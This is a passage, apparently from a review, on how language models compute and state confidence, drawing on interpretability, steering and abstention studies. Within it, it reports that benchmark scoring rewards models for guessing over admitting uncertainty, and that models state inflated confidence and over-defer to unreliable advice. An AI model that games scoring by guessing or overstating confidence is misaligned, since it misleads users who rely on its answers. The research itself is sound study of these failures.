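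An earlier paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), described one way a model can change its confidence without changing its answer. "Entropy neurons" in the last layer add a large vector to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they make the hidden state longer, and the final normalisation step divides the whole state by a measure of its size, so all the logits shrink together.

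Suppose a model has only two possible answers and their logits differ by 4.6, which gives the first a probability of 0.99. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the hidden state before normalisation, the difference halves to 2.3 and the first answer's probability falls to 0.91, but it remains the more likely one.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity. Fixing each of six entropy neurons affected the model's loss much less when the researchers also prevented the normalisation from adjusting. Preventing this adjustment made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and showed that these neurons lower confidence when a model is continuing a repeated passage, which limits the penalty if the repetition stops.

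Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how much the ignored directions contribute to calibration by deleting them from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same and ECE fluctuated slightly. Entropy neurons could still play a large role, because they act through the normalisation step before the unembedding matrix, and the deletion left that step intact.

Both studies concern the probability of a single token. If the prompt already contains a finished chain of reasoning, correcting the confidence in the last few layers can't recover the other chains the model might have written.

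### Training that rewards right answers

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Some of this post-training still uses the log loss on example responses, and some rewards the model for responses that score well. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained on example responses, and one that also underwent direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This result is consistent with the theory, since only the log loss rewards a model for matching frequencies.

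Rewarding a model only for accuracy pushes it towards all-or-none behaviour. Suppose that, for some set of questions, A is right 60% of the time and B is right the rest of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its samples, while a model that always answers A is right in 60%. Training therefore favours giving A a probability of 1. This improves accuracy, but the samples always agree, and neither the token probability nor repeated sampling shows the remaining 40% risk of error.

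Kalai and colleagues describe a related pressure from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

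Penalising errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or p > c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

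Their argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less about why they report high confidence when asked for a number. An accuracy benchmark gives a right answer the same point whether the model says it is 20% or 95% sure, so it rewards neither inflating the percentage nor making it accurate.

### Current models on very hard questions

Most independent calibration figures for the newest models are based on stated confidence. The best-known source is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares each group's gap before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

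The table's figures for o1 and o3 come from Scale AI in April 2025. Those for the other named models come from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* as of February 2026, and those for the three leading entries with a calibration figure come from Scale Labs' standings in autumn 2026. The last column adds accuracy to calibration error. A model that stated this sum as its confidence in every answer would have the same calibration error.

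| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| First place, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second place, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Third place, autumn 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

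Higher accuracy could account for the whole fall in calibration error from 83 for o1 to 39 for the autumn leader. A model that states 94% confidence in every answer has an error of 86 when 8% of its answers are right and 39 when 55% are. The second- and third-placed models make a fairer comparison because they are almost equally accurate. The difference between their errors, 20 and 51, must therefore come from how they state their confidence, so strong models still differ widely in calibration. The older o3 also had a lower error than most of its more accurate successors. Its average stated confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1.

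Without an AUROC, these figures can't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Developers' reports may use other measures. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination had "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. That finding doesn't establish better calibration, because a model can also hallucinate less by knowing more or abstaining more often.

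The benchmark also makes some models look more overconfident than they are, because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. If one of those models is calibrated and gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 900 will be right. The filter removes those 900 questions and keeps the other 100, on which the model is 90% confident and always wrong. This bias should be weaker for later models, which make different mistakes. Errors in the answer key also inflate measured overconfidence, because a confident, correct response to an affected question counts as an overconfident error. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

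## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model that states 94% confidence in answers that are right half the time may have no better estimate of its accuracy, or it may have one and report it badly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to trace how the model gets from an answer to a stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when asked. Under "cached retrieval", the model evaluates the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, stores the result in its hidden states and retrieves that result when asked.

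### The newline before the request

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, and questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Gemma first answered each question in a few words, without reasoning. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a newline and a request to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). The prompt ended in "Confidence:", so the model generated its report from the hidden state at the colon.

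The model can't attend to later positions, so the hidden state at the newline can't depend on the request that follows it. If that state contains a confidence estimate, the model must have computed it independently of the request. Under both hypotheses, the state at the final colon should contain a confidence estimate, so their predictions differ only at the newline.

Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative enough to justify tracing how the model computes it.

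### Four interventions on hidden states

The steering vector was the average hidden state over 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average over 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects stated confidence and not correctness. Adding the vector at the newline raised the reported confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the newline had no effect.

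This is some evidence, though not decisive, that something related to confidence exists before the model is asked for it. The vector might represent one input to confidence, such as how familiar the answer is, which the model combines with other information only when asked.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the newline state is enough to restore confidence. On 200 high-confidence trials, they replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so the model no longer had access to the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original newline state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. If confidence had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, for example, a recovery of that size would bring it back to about 0.27.

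Restoring the colon's state recovered nearly everything in the later layers, as expected, because the model computes its report directly from that state. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the partial recovery at the newline to the corrupted answer, which still affected every other position. They also accept that several overlapping mechanisms may produce the report.

The third experiment, ablation, left the answer intact and replaced the newline state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the confidence reports, again most strongly at layer 25. Replacing the colon's state disrupted them after layer 30. The newline state therefore normally contributes to the report, but the report doesn't depend on it entirely.

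To test whether the newline holds only the content of the answer, so that any change to it disturbs the report, the researchers swapped newline states between trials with questions and answers of similar length. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence reported for a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between trials with similar confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. A general disturbance would not move the report toward the confidence of the trial that supplied the state.

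### Where the final colon gets its information

The last experiment prevented chosen positions from attending to others. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the colon, so the experiment also used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the first token of the report changed.

| Blocked attention | Prompt | Reports changed |
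|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | Both | About 10% |
| From the colon to the token after the newline (control) | Both | About 10% |
| From the colon to the newline | Short | About 21% |
| From the newline to the answer | Short | About 20% |
| From all later tokens to the newline | Long | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the answer | Long | 70% |
| From all later tokens except the newline to the answer | Long | 40% |

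Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't compute its confidence at the colon by reading them directly. In the short prompt, the link from the answer to the newline mattered most at layers 22 to 28, and the link from the newline to the colon mattered most at layers 30 to 36. This order fits a model that first evaluates the answer and later retrieves the result.

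In the long prompt, blocking the colon's direct link to the newline had no effect, probably because the information also travels through the instructions. The model processes the instructions after it has started reading the request, so it may compute some of its confidence on request. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of reports still changed, so other tokens, including those in the instructions, normally take information from the answer too. The experiments show that a stored evaluation exists and affects the report, but they give weaker support to the researchers' view that the model produces the report mainly by retrieving that evaluation.

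### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal only summarises how probable the answer's tokens were. They predicted stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the newline state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

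They also tried steering, patching and ablation at the colon just before the answer, where the final hidden state determines the answer's first token. None of these affected stated confidence. A probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline in the same analysis. They conclude that Gemma's confidence is second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense.

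The 38% comes from layer 40, but the colon retrieves information from the newline at about layers 30 to 36, so the figure doesn't directly measure what the colon receives. It also describes variance in the reports rather than information about correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), so some of the additional variance could be bias or noise. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts had a correlation of only 0.63.

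### Other prompts and models

The newline had a similar role when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematical and multiple-choice questions. It also had a similar role in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect there than in Gemma.

Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, gave a more mixed result. Patching or swapping the state at the newline after its final answer changed its confidence, but ablating that state had no effect. Probing showed that information about confidence built up over the chain of thought and was about as easy to read at the chain's last token as at the newline. This suggests the model could get its confidence from the reasoning when the newline state was ablated. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low-confidence answers to study.

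### Predicting which errors a model can correct

A stored evaluation could also help a model notice mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. A new prompt then gave Gemma each question and the answer it had given, followed by a newline and an instruction to judge the answer correct or incorrect. Gemma was then given its verdict and answered again. It used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer.

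Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe of the newline state at layer 30, before the model had read the instruction to check its answer, predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958. Stated confidence and token probabilities combined reached 0.715.

A model can detect that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The researchers tested whether the newline state from the checking stage predicted which changes would succeed. They repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Gemma on MNLI, a task that involves labeling the relation between two statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling successful changes from unsuccessful ones. The output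 measures combine stated confidence, token probabilities and the strength of the verdict.

| Model and task | Wrong answers changed | Output measures | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 741 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MNLI | 663 | 0.512 | 0.862 |

For Gemma's trivia answers, the newline state contains some information that the outputs lack, but an AUROC of 0.614 is too low to be of much practical use. The MNLI score is far higher, but that task is simpler because the analysis covers cases where Gemma first answered "neutral", which leaves only two labels once it rejects that one. If most failed corrections involved one of the two, a probe could score well by detecting which one the model already favoured.

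Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma check wrong answers written by another model. The probe predicted whether Gemma would correct an answer successfully, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its own, so the probe may partly have detected whether Gemma could already answer the question.

Interventions on error detection gave a clearer result than those on stated confidence. d′ measures how well the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Corrupting the answer's tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. But replacing the newline state alone with an average had no detectable effect. At layer 27, replacing the state at the answer's last token lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both states lowered it to 0.31. The newline state is therefore enough to restore most of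 Gemma's error detection, but it isn't necessary, because the answer's last token carries overlapping information. Qwen showed the same pattern.

### Components that inflate confidence

A model could store a reasonable evaluation and still exaggerate it in the report. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, and then asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. Since many numbers can express high confidence, they measured the model's overall leaning just before it wrote one:

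logit difference = average logit of high numbers − average logit of low numbers

The high numbers were 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low ones were 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, each represented by its first token. The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the true one, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model again. The change in the logit difference correlated with the change in the number the model stated, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

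Zhao and colleagues then kept only the wrong answers for which substituting the true answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. This drop is odd because a model that recognised the true answer should have become more confident. To find the components responsible, they used gradients to approximate activation patching, which would otherwise require a separate run for every connection in the model.

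On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, Qwen's ten highest-scoring components were nine feed-forward networks and one attention head. All but one were in the last third of the model. Eight of the ten also ranked in the top ten on two other datasets. Llama's ten were eight feed-forward networks and two attention heads, but several of the components in the earliest layers had no effect when the researchers replaced them one at a time. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the logit difference in both models.

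These components seem to support confidence in whatever the model itself answered, and they do not detect whether an answer is true. Replacing Qwen's answer with a different, plausible wrong answer lowered the logit difference by 7.71, almost as much as replacing it with the true answer (8.50), and the same ten components ranked highest. This conclusion covers only the selected cases. In cases where the true answer raised confidence, none of the ten main components were the same.

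All the interventions on these components took place at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its report. The results are consistent with a stored evaluation that later components raise, but neither team tested that whole chain in one model.

### Lower calibration error, but what about discrimination?

To correct the overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues steered the ten components while the model reported its confidence:

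new output = output − α × v

Here v is a component's average output after the model's own wrong answer minus its average output after the true one, and α sets the strength. Each component has one v, computed from the selected cases and used for every question. Applying v lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

Both models were usually wrong on PopQA, so lowering every stated confidence to the average accuracy would also have removed nearly all the calibration error. Zhao and colleagues give no AUROC, but we can use their Brier scores to partly check whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence and ECE imply that Qwen was right about 17% of the time and Llama about 20%. Always reporting this average accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141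 for Qwen and about 0.16 for Llama.

| Model and setting | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.141 |
| Qwen, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 | About 0.16 |
| Llama, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | About 0.16 |
| Llama, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | About 0.16 |

Qwen retained some discrimination. Its Brier score of 0.130 is better than the constant report's, though its calibration is still imperfect. The reliability term of the Brier score can't be smaller than the squared ECE, 0.012 here, so resolution must be at least 0.141 + 0.012 − 0.130 = 0.023, compared with zero for a constant report.

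Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 gave Llama its lowest calibration error, cutting ECE from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, about what it would get by reporting 20% for every answer. The weaker setting, α = 0.5, is therefore better for deciding which answers to check. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether steering made either model's reports better or worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

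Converting the reported numbers afterward improves calibration at least as well as steering does. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy using answers already marked right or wrong, gave Llama an ECE of 0.008 on held-out PopQA questions. Because the curve always rises, it leaves AUROC unchanged. Steering is more useful as evidence about which components affect the reports, and its effect isn't limited to the smallest models. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering the corresponding components lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

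### A graded evaluation after a fixed answer

After Gemma commits to an answer, its hidden state at the newline contains more than the chosen answer and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It could therefore also show how well supported the answer was. Among the wrong answers that Gemma endorsed when checking them, a probe of the newline state predicted which ones it would nevertheless change, with an AUROC of 0.867, so the state distinguished between answers that had received the same verdict.

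In their experiments on Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues copied the answer into a new prompt, so the hidden states from the original run were no longer available. Gemma must have evaluated the answer again from the text, so the results don't show that the graded quantity behind the original choice survived. They show that the model computes its confidence while processing a completed answer, before any request for it, although Kumaran and colleagues describe the confidence as computed during answer generation.

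Gemma also evaluates answers it never chose. In the error-detection study, its average confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers from another model, 0.12 for clearly wrong ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones. These graded ratings therefore can't be left over from a decision.

The question remains in a transformer's input after it answers, so the model can compare the two and compute a graded confidence even if the original choice left no trace of how close it was. An all-or-none choice therefore does little to limit the confidence the model can state afterwards. That confidence is limited by how well the model can evaluate a finished answer and how accurately it reports the result.

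## Stated confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model is ready to stand by its answer, which might make it a poor guide to correctness. Kumaran calls this readiness "commitment". It isn't the same as an answer being fixed, because a model may clearly favour one answer and still withhold it.

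The experiments have two stages. In the first, the model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer in a separate prompt and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In the second, the model sees the same question and answer in a new prompt and must either give the answer to a user or abstain. The first-stage prompts don't mention abstention. The design comes from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a possible reward. Researchers use the rat's waiting time as the measure of its confidence. A model can also rate its confidence, so researchers can compare the rating with its later decision and with whether the answer was correct.

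### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran measures how much better confidence predicts the later decision than it predicts correctness:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model stands by has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. For Gemma 4 on one set of questions, the two AUROCs were 0.796 and 0.533, a gap of 0.263.

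The table gives the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning. SimpleQA consists of factual questions, here with four options each. MMLU-Pro has harder science and mathematics questions with ten options each. The models rated their confidence once by choosing one of ten phrases and once by giving a number from 0 to 100. The token probability is the model's probability for the option it chose, calibrated on separate questions.

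| Model and questions | Rating in words | Rating as a number | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
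| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was 0.13 for ratings in words and about 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings in words. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are uninformative because almost all of them were 100.

The decisions were only weakly related to correctness. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. Used as a confidence score, those decisions would have an AUROC of 0.51 for correctness. Qwen's decisions on MMLU-Pro were the most closely related to correctness, but their AUROC would still be only 0.61.

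### A threshold can produce the same gap

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model forms a noisy estimate of whether its answer is right, reports that estimate as its confidence, and abstains whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. The estimate will predict the decision very well because it determines the decision, but it will predict correctness less well because it is noisy.

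The earlier example with normally distributed noise shows how large this effect can be. Confidence computed from the decision variable d was as accurate as the evidence allowed, and its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.80. If the system abstained whenever that confidence was below a fixed threshold, the AUROC for predicting abstention would be 1, a gap of 0.20. Most of the gaps in the table are smaller.

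Kumaran acknowledges this problem and tries to solve it by removing the part of stated confidence that it shares with token probabilities, which serve as a stand-in for the evidence. A regression splits each rating in two:

stated confidence = a + b × token probability + residual

Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual left after removing what token probabilities explain is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If stated confidence also has a component tied to the decision, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the residual of the ratings in words had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When the ratings were instead removed from the token probabilities, the medians were 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.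 Each measure therefore contains information about the decision that the other lacks, but only token probabilities add much information about correctness.

However, the test doesn't rule out a noisy estimate if the report and the decision share the same noise. Suppose the estimate is the sum of the evidence and a random error, both normally distributed with equal variance, and the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest estimates. Removing the evidence leaves only the error, which is unrelated to correctness. The error still predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, because it helps determine whether each estimate falls above or below the threshold. The observed pattern is therefore evidence only against noise that enters the report after the model has formed the estimate it uses to decide.

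Kumaran also gives weight to cases in which the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with lower residual confidence were more often right. This can happen when ratings bunch at the top of the scale. If every rating is the same, subtracting a multiple of the token probability ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were nearly constant, and their residual had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.205 that reversing the token probabilities would give. Gemma 4's ratings in words on SimpleQA averaged about 0.93 on a scale that ended at 0.95, so the same artifact probably affects them.

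A regression that combined all three measures gives firmer evidence that stated confidence added little information about correctness. Token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in whether answers were right, while a stated rating typically made a unique contribution of about 2%.

### Reading the later decision in advance

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after its SimpleQA answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstention. In the earlier experiments, Gemma 3 stored an evaluation of its answer at this position. A probe for the later abstention decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, and a probe for correctness reached 0.66. All three confidence measures together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the hidden state contained information about the decision that those measures lacked. In Gemma 3, the decision probe reached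 0.95 and the correctness probe 0.64.

The model's later decision is in principle more predictable than the correctness of its answer, though. With greedy decoding, the model's computation fully determines that decision, so an ideal probe could predict it perfectly. Correctness also depends on facts that the model may never have learned. We would expect a large difference between the probes for any model that applies a consistent rule to imperfect knowledge.

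Gemma 4's answers fell into two clusters, about three standard deviations apart, along the direction that the decision probe used. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Kumaran calls this a "near-categorical" signal. If the result holds up, it is evidence of discrete internal states, though they would represent whether to give an answer rather than which answer to give.

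However, the clusters may partly come from the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can split 2,000 training examples into two groups even if their labels are arbitrary. Two normal distributions this far apart would give an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than the probe's 0.94 on answers outside its training set. This suggests that the cluster analysis included answers the probe was trained on. Repeating the analysis on new answers would show how much of the separation is real.

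To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built a steering vector from the difference between Gemma 4's hidden states after answers it gave high confidence ratings and after answers it gave low ones. Kumaran then removed the part this vector shared with a similar vector for token probabilities, which left a direction specific to stated confidence, and added that direction at the end of the abstention prompt on 200 questions not used to build it. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The direction specific to token probabilities also changed the abstention rate, so the decision to abstain depends on both stated confidence and token probabilities.

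### The gap in reasoning models

Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. The table gives the decision-truth gap for their ratings in words on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (a hard set of graduate-level questions), and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3 235B, reasoning | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
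| Kimi K2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The median gap was 0.16, and only Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam had a negative gap. Token probabilities were available in seven of the sixteen cases, and the gaps for token probabilities centred near zero. But token probabilities are a weak stand-in for evidence here, because a model that has finished reasoning gives its answer a probability close to 1. In four of the seven cases, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. Removing token probabilities from the ratings therefore takes out much less of the evidence than it does for models that answer directly.

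The models also had their own reasoning in context when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to abstain. A remark such as "I'm not sure about this step" could lower the rating and make abstention more likely, even if the doubt was unfounded. The gap in reasoning models may partly measure how the models respond to the same text under two different prompts.

### Steering a model towards abstention

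An earlier study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), produced much larger steering effects. It gave four models 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA. In the first phase the models had to answer, and in the second they could abstain by choosing a fifth option. The third phase added steering, and in the fourth the models were told how confident they had to be before answering.

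GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions when it was allowed to. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The token probability from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and its likelihood of abstaining changed gradually around that point. In all four models, adding stated confidence improved the prediction further, although stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers.

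For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

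The direction they used may encode a preference for or against abstaining as well as confidence, because they built it by contrasting questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with questions on which the margin was small. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between the abstain option and the answers. But under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when the abstain option is the most probable, so this shift is close to being the decision itself. Kumaran's later vector avoids mixing confidence with a preference about abstaining, because it came from hidden states recorded before the model was told it could abstain.

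In the fourth phase, the prompt set thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was already as likely to abstain as to answer. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold almost equal weight. GPT-4o gave its confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold, and Gemma gave it about two thirds as much.

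Gemma 3's hidden states also predicted its stated confidence before it answered. A probe at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance. Kumaran's later paper suggests that the signal for abstention emerges mostly after the answer, because a probe at the end of the question predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.68. But the model hadn't read the answer options at that point, so some of the increase to 0.94 could come from reading the options rather than from choosing one.

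### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

A model might stand by its answer because it has settled on it, as an attractor network does. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested what makes models change their answers. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second prompt then gave it advice supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and Gemma answered again. This prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The study measured confidence by calibrated token probability, not by asking the model.

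Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in it by about 0.21. When the prompt gave no advice, Gemma never abandoned a visible answer, even though seeing it provided no new information. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

The bias depended on whether the prompt presented the answer as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the same answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it was shown no answer (31.3%). Gemma also wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. When the researchers replaced its right answers with wrong ones in an easy task about even numbers, it corrected 74.5% of them.

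At the same time, contrary advice affected Gemma too strongly. Bayes' rule says how far advice of a given accuracy should move a confidence estimate. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds in favour of its answer should fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.7 to 1

At a confidence of 0.63, Gemma should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule after contrary advice, and 1.10 times as far after agreement.

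On a question with two options, Gemma should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The table shows the confidence at which it actually switched half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser that is right half the time is only guessing, so its advice should have no effect.

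These results only partly resemble an attractor network, in which a settled choice resists contrary evidence up to a threshold and then changes. Gemma was more resistant when its first answer was visible: contrary advice changed 39.2% of visible answers, compared with 85.0% of hidden ones. Gemma also switched over a narrow range of confidence, but this sharp threshold appeared when the first answer was hidden. The new prompt then contained no record of Gemma's choice, so there was no settled state that could resist the advice.

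Gemma's resistance to changing a visible answer came from the text, and relabelling the answer was enough to remove it. Even with a visible answer, contrary advice had about twice the effect it should have had, after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. An attractor would have the opposite effect, because a settled choice should respond too little to weak contrary evidence. The resistance is better explained by how Gemma responds to text saying that it has already answered.

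This bias may also contribute to the decision-truth gap. In Kumaran's experiments, the prompts for rating confidence and for abstaining both included the words "Your previous answer", while the token probabilities were taken before the model had answered. If seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence more on some questions than on others, the model will give higher ratings and abstain less on those questions. The token probabilities can't reflect this increase, so it will remain in the residual.

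### A decision or a second rating?

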